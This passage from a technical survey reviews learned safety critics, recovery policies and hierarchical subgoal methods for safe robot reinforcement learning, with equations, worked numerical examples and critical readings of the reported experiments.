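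## Learning where danger lies and how to get away from it: safety critics and recovery policies (2017 to 2021)

The filters of the late 2010s depend on information that a designer supplies in advance, such as a specification, equations of motion or a measured signal with a known limit. For many tasks, nobody can write this information down. A designer can easily recognise that a robot has toppled a block, but would struggle to list the movements that will topple it. From 2017 on, researchers trained networks on experience to predict such failures, and then trained separate policies to get the robot away from them.

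### Learned resets and early aborts

A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state. The reset policy earns reward for being in states that resemble the start, such as standing upright in a running task.

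Training the reset policy also produces an estimate $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ of the reward it would collect if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ and the reset policy then took over. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ estimates the probability of a successful reset. Before each forward action, the system checks whether this estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$. If it is, the system discards the action and the reset policy takes control immediately, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. The permitted region grows during training. For example, a robot pushing a puck around a table may at first have to stay close to the start, but can go nearer the edge once the reset policy has learned to pull the puck back from there.

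Estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so the system trains 20 networks from different random starting points. By default, it aborts if any network's value is below the threshold. With only one network, the robot never learned the pushing task. If the reset policy fails after a set number of attempts, the system requests a manual reset.

In simulation, the method reached the same reward on the pushing task as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. On a task where a two-legged runner could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and reached a higher final reward, probably because the runner spent less time at the bottom of the cliff. These figures are medians over those of the five runs that solved the task.

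The method treats an action as safe if the robot can undo it, but a reversible action can still do harm. For example, a peg that presses on a wall with 40 newtons can return to its starting point, but it has still exceeded a 30-newton limit. Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that their method counts all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

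### Estimating the probability of a violation

A safety critic predicts violations directly. It is a network $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs on the equation

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

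where $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step through the value of the next. In a violation, the factor $1-c_t$ removes the second term because the episode (one run of the task) ends there. Each episode therefore contains at most one violation, and the value cannot exceed 1. In any other state, the value is the expected value at the next step, reduced by the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. Training repeatedly moves the network's output towards the right-hand side, so information about a failure spreads backwards to the steps that led to it.

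Because of the discount, the critic's value combines how likely a violation is and how soon it will happen into one number. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$, a certain violation at the next step has a value of 0.8, and a certain violation four steps away has a value of 0.41. An even chance of a violation at the next step has almost the same value, 0.4. A threshold on the critic's value therefore also limits how far ahead a violation can trigger a warning.

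The estimate also depends on what the agent does afterwards. A careful step towards a ledge looks dangerous if the data come from an untrained policy that then falls off. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid overestimating the danger in this way by training the critic on data from a policy that the critic itself already restricts. They do this where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulation or on a slow-moving robot, and then train the policy on a harder task with the critic in place. At each step, the system draws several candidate actions from the policy and discards those with an estimate above a threshold $\epsilon$. If none remains, it runs the candidate with the lowest estimate. Although the method has no separate recovery policy, these last-resort actions mostly steadied the robot, which then earned little further reward in that episode.

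They tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits while noise disturbed its movements. With $\epsilon=0.2$ it took the narrow bridge between the pits, and with $\epsilon=0.05$ it took the long way round. It fell in only 1% of training episodes. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, roughly a third as often as without the critic. A five-fingered hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but an unconstrained policy became better at rotating it.

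Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the policy stays below the risk threshold throughout this second phase of training, under assumptions they do not impose in their experiments. They assume that the critic is exact, that its training data cover everything the agent meets later, and that every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state. The last assumption rules out irrecoverable situations, such as when the car is too close to the pedestrian to stop.

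Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with the critic's errors by making it overestimate risk on purpose. They add a term to the usual training error:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. An action the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from the data alone. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the effect.

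Their system draws up to 100 candidate actions and also adjusts its threshold to the recent failure rate:

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-F),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $F$ is the average in the previous round of training. If $\chi=0.03$ and the robot failed in 5% of the last episodes, $\epsilon$ is negative, so no action passes and the system always runs the least risky candidate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in each update, which lets them prove an upper bound on the failure probability of the next policy. One term of the bound is divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, however. With $\gamma=0.99$ this multiplies it by 10,000, so the bound is loose unless the policy changes very slowly or the critic overestimates risk by a lot.

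On simulated tasks that included pushing a block and walking on four legs, the method had failure rates up to 50% lower than earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Some failures remained even with $\chi$ set to 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Such early failures are hard to avoid unless someone gives the agent examples of violations first. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

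### Separate policies for the task and for recovery

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, supply such examples and also divide the work between two policies. They argue that a single policy trained for both reward and safety can perform poorly at the task, because the two aims often conflict. The task policy $\pi_{\text{task}}$ maximises reward and has no safety term in its objective. The recovery policy $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ minimises the risk that a safety critic estimates. The critic follows the same Bellman equation as above and evaluates the combined behaviour of the two policies.

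The critic divides all pairs of states and actions into a safe set and a recovery set:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}}=\{(s,a): Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\},\qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}}=\text{all other pairs}.$$

At every step the task policy proposes an action $a_t^{\text{task}}$, and the system runs

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if }(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}},\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{if }(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}}.\end{cases}$$

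Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the peg in the maze is next to a loose sphere. The task policy proposes a push forward with an estimated risk of 0.4, so the recovery policy acts instead and perhaps moves the peg back. If the next proposal has an estimated risk of 0.1, the task policy takes control again. Unlike in *Leave no Trace*, the peg does not have to return to its starting point. Because the sets contain actions as well as states, the switch can happen before the risky push. But the rule does not check the recovery action, so the system runs it even if its estimated risk is also above the threshold.

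Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version learns to predict how the robot and its surroundings will move, and plans with those predictions. It simulates many sequences of actions over a horizon of $H$ steps, between 5 and 15 depending on the task, and looks for the one with the lowest total risk,

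$$\sum_{i=0}^{H}Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat s_{t+i},a_{t+i}),$$

where $\hat s$ is a predicted state. It then runs the first action and plans again at the next step.

Before the task policy takes any actions, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded steps that include violations but do not need to show the task being solved. In the navigation tasks, the researchers started the agent at random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with toppling blocks, they guided the gripper towards a block and added random noise to the commands once it was close. These recordings contained 20,000 steps, including 363 violations. The violations are real, but they happen under human supervision or with a simple controller whose behaviour is known. All three networks continue to learn once the robot starts on the task.

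### Training the task policy on what it proposed

When the recovery policy steps in, the proposed action and the executed action differ, and the learning algorithm has to record one of them. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the task policy the action it proposed, together with the state and reward that followed the executed one:

$$(s_t,\;a_t^{\text{task}},\;s_{t+1},\;r_t).$$

The critic and the recovery policy train on the same step with the executed action $a_t$, because they need to learn what that action does.

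In the peg example, suppose the task policy proposes a push to the right and the recovery policy moves the peg to the left instead. If the record contained the executed action, the task policy would learn only that moving left earns no reward. If it had overestimated the value of pushing right, it would keep proposing that push, the recovery policy would keep overruling it, and the peg would make no progress. With the proposed action in the record, the task policy learns that proposing a push to the right at this point moves the peg left and earns no reward, so it looks for another route. In an experiment on the block task without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

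The relabelled record accurately describes a modified environment in which the recovery policy is part of the dynamics. That environment changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy does. The task policy learns from a store of up to a million past steps, some of which show how an older recovery policy responded. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of learning in a changing environment is unfinished, and in their own informal argument they assume that the environment stays fixed after initial training. Cheng and colleagues' barrier-function method handles the same mismatch by training on an action close to the one the car carried out, and some later systems train on the executed action itself.

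### What the experiments compared

The simulated tests covered six tasks, with ten runs of each method from different random seeds. In four tasks, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, using only camera images in one of them. In the other two, a gripper had to pull a red block out from among others, and tilting any block by 15 degrees or more counted as a violation. One of these also had a second arm moving in and out of the workspace. In all six tasks, a violation ended the episode.

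The comparison included an unconstrained policy and five earlier safe methods. One of the five subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward after each violation. The other four use a safety critic to change how a single policy learns. One of these, by Srinivasan and colleagues, also rejects risky actions. All four received the same critic design and recorded violations as Recovery RL, so the simulated tests are a fairly direct comparison of ways to use a critic.

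The physical test used a da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms and imprecise control. The robot had to bring the tip of its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method three times. In this test, they compared Recovery RL only with the unconstrained policy and one safe method, which adjusts a penalty on the critic's estimate during training.

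Their main measure is the ratio of successes to violations, counted from the start of training:

$$\frac{1+\text{number of successes}}{1+\text{number of violations}}.$$

The ones are added to prevent division by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the surgical robot. On the two block tasks, only the model-based version achieved this, and the model-free version did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

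The initial training on recorded violations was essential for these results, while switching off later updates to the critic and the recovery policy did much less harm. On the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, but results were much worse with fewer. If violations were as frequent in this smaller set as in the full one, it contained about 18, few enough to stage by hand. However, every method on this task also started with 1,000 steps of block-lifting demonstrations.

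The ratio hides differences that matter for safety. A robot with 399 successes and 19 violations scores (399 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 20, and so does one with 99 successes and 4 violations, although the first has had almost five times as many accidents. The ratio is also unstable when violations are rare. After 99 successes, the first violation cuts the score from 100 to 50. It counts a light touch the same as a broken instrument, and it ignores episodes that end in neither success nor violation. The researchers also tuned every method to maximise this ratio, so a designer who cares much more about accidents than about successes might have tuned them differently and got a different ranking. They do report the two counts separately. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on all the simulated tasks, and where another method had fewer violations, it also had fewer successes. The advantage is real,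 but the factor of 20 does not mean 20 times fewer accidents.

### Violations with the recovery policy already in control

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded which policy was in control when each violation occurred. The table below gives the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control. It leaves out the two simplest navigation tasks, which had almost no violations. The look-ahead, calculated from the settings they report, is the largest number of steps $n$ for which $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,n}>\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. This is how far ahead an exact critic would flag a violation that is certain to happen. Where the two versions differ, the model-free value comes first.

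| Task | Look-ahead in steps | Recovery active, model-free | Recovery active, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 5 | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks | 4 / 6 | 95% | 98% |
| Blocks with moving arm | 6 / 8 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 5 | 0% | not run |

In both mazes and on the basic block task, the critic had usually detected the danger before a violation, but the recovery policy had failed to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a system that detects danger but cannot escape it could call a human supervisor. That would work only if the warning came early enough for a person to respond, and the look-ahead on these tasks is only a few steps.

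The numbers do not show whether a recovery policy failed because it was poor or because the critic activated it too late. If the critic reacts only when a collision is already unavoidable, the recovery policy takes over but cannot prevent it, and the violation counts as a recovery error. The discount makes this possible even with a perfect critic. In the maze, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.15. A certain collision three steps away has a value of $0.5^3=0.125$, which is below the threshold, so the task policy stays in control. At two steps the value is 0.25 and the recovery policy takes over. An agent that needs three steps to stop would then hit the wall every time with its recovery policy active, and each collision would count as a recovery error.

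This limits what faster checking can achieve. If the recovery policy is already in control, more frequent checks help only if they made it take over earlier or let it correct its own movements more often. They can also shorten the warning. The maze setting of two steps gives 0.2 seconds of warning at 10 decisions a second, but only 2 milliseconds at 1,000 checks a second. Keeping the 0.2 seconds would require a $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ of about 0.99. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount factor too far in their navigation tasks, high risk estimates spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. A longer warning therefore needs a more accurate critic as well as a faster one.

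On the surgical robot, by contrast, none of the violations occurred while the recovery policy was active, so the critic had missed the danger before each one. The critic's input was a camera image reduced to 48 by 64 pixels, and running the critic more often would not help if its estimates were wrong. In the block task with the moving arm, 73% of the violations with model-based recovery happened while the task policy was in control, compared with 2% without the moving arm. The two tasks used slightly different thresholds, but the difference suggests that a moving obstacle is harder for a critic to predict than stationary blocks.

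### Grading the response by risk

Recovery RL either runs the proposed action unchanged or replaces it completely. If the threshold is high, the recovery policy may take over too late, and if it is low, the recovery policy keeps interrupting the task. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, adds a milder response between these two options. Its task policy is already trained and stays frozen, as it would if a robot's owner had bought it from another company.

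Their critic has two outputs. One estimates the risk of a collision, $Q_H$. The other estimates a continuous cost, $Q_S$, that starts to rise earlier. This cost depends on how close the robot is to an obstacle, whether it is moving towards it, and how many of the next steps in the training data were dangerously close. At each control step, the system goes through the following checks:

- If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, it runs the proposed action.
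- If the collision risk is high and the obstacle is very close, a recovery policy takes over and adds a correction to the proposed action.
- If the risk is moderate, or if two copies of the critic disagree, the system searches for a safer action close to the proposed one.

The search in the last case samples nearby actions and scores each candidate $\tilde a$ by

$$Q_H(s,\tilde a)+w_S\,Q_S(s,\tilde a)+w_d\,\|\tilde a-a\|^2,$$

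where $a$ is the proposed action and the last term penalises large changes. It refines the best candidates and accepts the result only if the collision risk falls by a set margin. If no candidate achieves this, the system runs the original action, even though it has just judged it risky.

Chen and Nan compared this system with Recovery RL in two simulated mazes, with three seeds and 100 episodes per seed. In the medium maze, the robot collided at least once in 59% of episodes without protection, 41% with Recovery RL and 29% with the graded response. In the large maze, the figures were 65%, 69% and 41%, so collisions were slightly more common with Recovery RL than without protection. With the graded response, the robot reached its goal about as often as without protection. The comparison probably puts Recovery RL at a disadvantage, because its task policy normally learns to adapt to the recovery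 policy, whereas here the learned methods shared a task policy trained beforehand. Episodes also continued after a collision, so a robot could hit the same wall many times.

A separate test removed one layer at a time and gives better evidence for grading itself. In the medium maze, the collision rate was 62% without protection, 46% with small corrections only, 42% with recovery only and 31% with both. In the large maze, it was 46% with small corrections only, 51% with recovery only and 40% with both. Chen and Nan attribute the reversal between the two single layers to the large maze's more complex corridors, where the robot spends longer at moderate risk before recovery takes over, so small corrections have more opportunity to work.

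On a simulated robot arm, the system reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 70% to zero over 100 episodes. However, the thesis defines a collision as coming within 2 cm of the obstacle and reports an average closest approach of 1.3 cm with the system running. An average of 1.3 cm is inconsistent with zero collisions unless the two distances were measured differently, so the result needs checking.

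Chen and Nan also tested a hazard that arises during execution. In the large maze, they overrode the system's chosen actions for five steps and pushed the agent towards danger. The average number of collisions per episode fell from 15.5 without protection to 8.4 with the graded response, but the share of episodes with at least one collision fell only from 78% to 66%. The system could do nothing during the push, and its benefit came mostly from getting the agent away from the wall afterwards.

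## Choosing safe subgoals and leaving the motion to a controller (2021 to 2024)

In the Recovery RL experiments, even an exact safety critic would have flagged a collision that was certain to happen only two to eight steps ahead. That may be enough warning to stop in front of a wall, but not to detect that a corridor is a dead end. From 2021 on, several groups split the policy into a high-level part that takes safety into account when choosing subgoals and a low-level part that moves the robot to them.

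### The case for looking further ahead

In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) observe that methods with safety constraints had done well mainly on short tasks. Their example of a long task is cleaning several areas of a house with a robot that must avoid the stairs and keep enough charge to return to its dock. No single movement empties the battery, so the robot can't determine when to turn back by checking only its next movement.

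Discounting adds to the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost 500 steps away counts for $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7% of its size. A high-level policy that sets a subgoal every 10 steps is 50 decisions away from the same cost, which counts for about 60% of its size if the discount factor per decision is also 0.99.

A high-level policy may also learn more easily from rare accidents. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning Through Hierarchical Policies*, Liu and Sun (2022) use a fixed set of recordings in which unsafe actions are rare. They train a high-level policy to choose target states that a low-level policy can reach with high reward and few unsafe actions. Suppose one recorded action in 200 is unsafe, independently of the others. If the high-level policy learns from stretches of 20 actions, about 10% of its examples contain at least one unsafe action, compared with 0.5%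 for a policy that learns from single actions.

Choosing safe subgoals helps only if the low-level policy carries them out roughly as planned. Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022) point out in *HiSaRL* that a robot with a safe plan can still behave unsafely, because its controller may not follow the plan closely.

### How far the robot may stray from the plan

Their example is a sweeping robot that has to reach its charger without hitting walls or cats. A planner with a map of the room uses standard search algorithms to find a collision-free chain of subgoals. The low-level controller learns by reinforcement learning and is rewarded at each step for how much closer the robot gets to the current subgoal. That reward doesn't account for cats, so the controller may swing wide on its way to the subgoal.

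The tracking error is the distance between the robot and its planned path. If we ignore the robot's width, a path that passes 20 cm from the nearest cat is safe only while the tracking error stays below 20 cm. An error of 25 cm may cause a collision even though the plan has not changed.

To bound the error, Xiong and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving that a system settles down. Let $x$ be the robot's state relative to the subgoal. The function $V$ must be zero at the subgoal, positive everywhere else, and must fall at every step:

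$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ for } x\neq 0,\qquad V(x_{t+1})<V(x_t).$$

A region of attraction is a set of states from which the controller brings the robot to its target. Xiong and colleagues define the region around a subgoal $g$ as all states $g+x$ with $V(x)<C$ for some constant $C$. A robot that starts inside the region can't leave it on the way to $g$, because $V(x_{t+1})<V(x_t)<C$.

Suppose $V$ is the squared distance to the subgoal, measured in centimetres, and $C=400$. The region is a circle of radius 20 cm. A robot 16 cm from the subgoal has a value of 256, and if the next step brings it to 14 cm, the value drops to 196. An obstacle 25 cm from the subgoal is outside the circle, so the planner may use that subgoal. If the obstacle is 18 cm away, the planner has to choose another subgoal.

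The real $V$ is a neural network fitted to a million recorded steps of the trained controller, so it requires no equations of motion and the region can have any shape. The high level therefore uses both the map and an estimate of the controller's tracking error. It searches for a short route and discards every subgoal whose region contains an obstacle.

While the robot moves, a shield monitors the regions around the last subgoal it reached and the next one. As long as the robot is in either region, it heads for the next subgoal. If it leaves the first region without entering the second, the shield sends it back to the last subgoal. This requires no separate recovery policy, but neighbouring regions have to overlap. If the regions are circles with a 20 cm radius, the subgoals must be less than 40 cm apart. At a spacing of 30 cm, the robot can stray about 13 cm to either side at the halfway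 point.

The shield reacts only after the robot has left the region. In the tests, a command could move the robot 5 cm in 0.1 seconds, so the robot could be about 5 cm outside before the shield turned it around. In the example with the 20 cm circle, the planner would need roughly 25 cm of clearance to be sure.

The network is also inexact. Across five versions, between 0 and 0.3% of test steps broke one of the conditions on $V$. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.3% means about one error every 34 seconds. Most errors are harmless, because a small rise in $V$ takes the robot out of the region only if the robot is already near the edge.

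Xiong and colleagues tested their system by attacking it. The robot drove past cats that it would hit if it strayed more than 30 cm from its path. The attack added noise, chosen to drive the robot off the path, to the state that the controller received or to its commands. When the noise affected only the controller's input, the tracking error stayed below 15 cm, even with 4 cm of noise at every step. When it also affected the input of the Lyapunov function, errors were much larger, and the first collision occurred with 4 cm of noise on 60% of the steps. So the shield can compensate for bad commands from the controller, but not for a wrong estimate of whether the robot is still inside its region.

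The method gives no proof of safety, and it assumes that obstacles don't move. If a cat walks 10 cm towards the path after the planner has finished, the clearance falls from 20 cm to 10 cm, but the region around the subgoal doesn't shrink.

### A safety layer below the subgoals

Other systems have no map and learn the high-level choice as well. In HIRO, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2018, a high-level policy sets a subgoal at regular intervals and a low-level policy earns reward for approaching it. Because both learn at once, the same subgoal leads to different movements as the low-level policy improves, which makes old experience misleading. HIRO therefore relabels the subgoals in its old records to fit the current low-level policy.

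*Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) combined HIRO with a safety layer, a filter like the one Dalal and colleagues built to correct single actions. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023) continued this work. According to Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, the layer replaces risky low-level actions, and the high-level policy is trained to choose subgoals that require few replacements.

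Suppose the high-level policy puts a subgoal directly behind a wall. The low-level policy drives at the wall, and the layer has to deflect it repeatedly. The high-level policy learns from these corrections that this is a poor subgoal and may try one in the doorway instead. It doesn't need the wall's location to learn which subgoals lead to corrections.

This works if the layer catches every dangerous action in time, but as Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out, the layer looks only one step ahead. Like the original layer by Dalal and colleagues, it therefore ignores stopping distance and may let a fast robot continue until a collision is unavoidable. If the high-level policy were trained only on the number of corrections, it would also wrongly learn to favor such a fast approach over a slow one with several small corrections.

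In simulation, Roza, Roscher and Günnemann found that their hierarchy kept its performance under safety constraints in scenarios where a single policy got worse. This supports splitting the policy, but the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the subgoals and how much from the constraint handling at the lower level. Gorbov and colleagues classify a method they call Safe HIRO as having no safe subgoals, whereas their own system uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state, to learn which subgoals are safe.

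### One cost limit for the whole task

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023) instead applies the limit on total cost only to the high-level policy. In its method, HiLiTE, this policy chooses from a small set of fixed subgoals, and the low-level policy tries to reach each one at the lowest cost it can.

An obvious alternative would be to give the low-level policy its own share of the budget with every subgoal. Pankayaraj and Varakantham reject this for three reasons:

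- A share can be any number, so the high-level policy would have infinitely many combinations of subgoal and budget to choose from.
- Hierarchical methods usually reward the low-level policy for getting closer to the subgoal. With a budget to respect, it might learn to stop short of the subgoal, because stopping costs nothing.
- Nobody knows in advance how to divide the total. If the shares are too small, the agent can't do the task, and if they are too large, it may overspend.

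The low-level policy in HiLiTE therefore earns reward only when it arrives, and it picks the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_C(s,a)$. Here $Q$ estimates the future reward, $Q_C$ estimates the future cost, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost. The high-level policy must satisfy

$$B(s)+F(s)-L(s)\ \le\ C .$$

$B$ estimates the cost from the start of the task through the current subtask (the move to the next subgoal), and $F$ estimates the cost from the current subtask to the end of the task. Both include the current subtask, so the formula subtracts its expected cost $L$ once.

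Suppose the limit is 30 and stepping into a pit costs 10. The agent has stepped into one pit so far and is expected to step into one more on the way to the next subgoal and another after that. Then $B=20$, $F=20$ and $L=10$, so $B+F-L=30$ and the high-level policy may go ahead. This assumes that $L$ is right. If the low-level policy takes the agent into two pits instead of one before the next subgoal, the expected total rises to 40. The high-level policy can look for a lower-cost route once the agent reaches that subgoal, but it can't interrupt the subtask or undo the cost. That is tolerable when the limit is on battery charge, but not when a single cost event is a collision with a person. As in any CMDP, the limit also holds only on average.

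Most of the mathematics in the paper concerns $B$. An earlier method learns such a backward estimate from ordinary experience when every decision lasts one step. Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that this still works when decisions last different lengths of time, provided every subtask ends after a finite number of steps.

The researchers tested HiLiTE on small maps with pits. In one, Four Rooms, the short route to the goal was full of pits and the safe route was a long detour. With a limit of 30, or three pits, two leading methods without a hierarchy exceeded the limit. HiLiTE stayed within it and earned as much reward as a hierarchy without any constraint. In another map, the agent earned 5,000 points for reaching the goal with a key and 1,000 without it. The methods without a hierarchy respected limits of 60 and 90 but earned much less than HiLiTE, which came close to the unconstrained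 hierarchy. Because the unconstrained hierarchy also did well, the extra reward probably comes from having good subgoals to choose from, while HiLiTE contributes by keeping the agent within the limit. The researchers fixed those subgoals in advance, which is easy on a small map and harder in a real building.

Lu and colleagues replaced the learned high-level policy with a search. Their low-level policy learns the distribution of costs that may arise between two nearby states. The high level then searches for waypoints whose total cost stays within a limit, either on average or at a chosen percentile. A percentile limit can rule out rare disasters that an average limit might allow. For example, a route that has a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 50 in the other 10% has an average cost of 5, so it meets a limit of 10 on average. At the 95th percentile its cost is 50, so the search would reject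 it.

### Turning a subgoal into a safe path

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, take safety out of the learning problem altogether. Their high-level policy outputs a subgoal and maximises reward, with no cost term. A trajectory optimiser, an algorithm that searches for the best path under given constraints, then plans a route to the subgoal, and a third component follows the route. Written in simplified form, the optimiser looks for waypoints $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that solve

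$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_N}\ \|x_N-g\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_i-o_j\|\ \ge\ \epsilon'\ \text{ for all } i,j ,$$

where $g$ is the subgoal and $o_j$ is the position of obstacle $j$. The path must also begin at the robot's position and be smooth.

The constraints require the path to avoid obstacles, but not to reach the subgoal. If the policy chooses a point inside an obstacle, the path ends as close to that point as the optimiser can safely get. The policy can therefore learn without any information about cost, and it stops choosing such subgoals if they bring no reward.

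The optimiser needs much more information. It has to know roughly where every obstacle is and which objects the robot is allowed to touch. It also assumes that the obstacles don't move and that the robot can follow any sufficiently smooth path. To allow for errors, Yang and colleagues set the planning distance $\epsilon'$ at or above the required distance $\epsilon$. If the robot has to stay 20 cm away from obstacles and the optimiser plans for 30 cm, perception and tracking errors can total 10 cm before the robot violates the constraint. Unlike in HiSaRL, the designer picks this margin without using any measurement of the follower's errors. For most of their robots, the follower is a policy that learned to reach random targets in an empty space. If it cuts a corner by more than the margin, nothing stops it until the next plan. The constraint also applies only at the waypoints, so they must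 be close together.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Push tasks, a robot must push a box to a goal without hitting obstacles. The table gives the results on the two harder versions, one with a simple point robot and one with a car. Cost is the average number of steps per episode in which the robot violates a constraint.

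| Method | PointPush2: success | Cost | CarPush2: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 57% | 0.00 | 58% | 0.25 |
| CPO | 40% | 27.40 | 38% | 41.58 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3% | 4.81 | 1% | 54.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2% | 4.73 | 0% | 7.28 |
| SEditor | 1% | 0.44 | 1% | 1.29 |
| CVPO | 0% | 17.60 | 0% | 43.62 |

The other methods all learn reward and safety together, without a path planner. Yang and colleagues count a method as unsafe if its cost exceeds 10. Of the other methods that stay within this limit, the best succeeds 3% of the time on PointPush2, so a success rate of 57% is about 20 times as high.

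That factor depends on the choice of task and threshold. On the easier PointPush1, CPO succeeded in 77% of episodes with a cost of 5, while the new method succeeded in 84% with no cost. The researchers also set the permitted cost to 0 instead of the usual 25, which they say made the Lagrangian methods much worse. Still, the more important result is that no other method combined a high success rate with a low cost on the harder tasks.

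Further tests link the advantage to the optimiser. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a policy trained to reach nearby targets safely, the cost on three easier tasks rose from 0 to between 7 and 40. This policy had not become safe during training, even over short distances. When they kept the optimiser but gave it exact obstacle positions, the cost stayed at 0 and the reward rose, from 4.3 to 10 for the robot with the simplest dynamics. In these tests, the margin was therefore large enough to absorb the noise in the positions, which lowered the reward but did not make the robot less safe.

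On a real robot arm that pushed a box with its fingertip, the system succeeded in 8 of 10 layouts, while TRPO-Lagrangian succeeded in none. Neither method violated a constraint. In the two failed layouts, the system ran out of time or got stuck near obstacles, as expected from a planner that prioritizes keeping its distance from obstacles over making progress.

The system is less suited to learning on a real machine because it violates constraints during training. In that phase, the researchers fixed the weight on the safety constraints to save computing time and encourage exploration, and let the optimiser adjust it only afterwards. Planning is also slow. The optimiser ran every ten steps and took 0.76 seconds on average, during which a robot that kept moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 38 cm on the old plan. This may do no harm if the obstacles are fixed, but a person could walk into the path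 in that time.

### Safe skills and subgoals for training

The high-level policy can also choose among skills instead of places. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) had already added safety to the learning of options, which are extended courses of action. In driving, *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) gives the high-level policy a set of low-level controllers that each plan safe trajectories by optimisation or sampling. Reinforcement learning only chooses which one drives. A poor choice may make the car slow or hesitant, but should not make it crash, as long as the chosen controller is safe in the current traffic. If all the controllers rely on the same wrong prediction of what another driver will do, switching between them doesn't help.

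SPEIS, a method from 2024, uses subgoals only for training. One policy learns to reach targets while keeping to a cost limit, and a second policy learns from its experience to set intermediate targets on long routes. After training, the first policy drives the robot to the final goal alone. A bad subgoal can then no longer send the robot into danger, but the first policy must have learned during training to get around dead ends, because it no longer has a high-level policy to steer it.

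### Maps, margins and narrow gaps

HiSaRL's planner and the trajectory optimiser need the obstacles' locations. HiLiTE and the systems based on HIRO don't need a map, but they have to learn which subgoals are unsafe from experience that includes safety violations.

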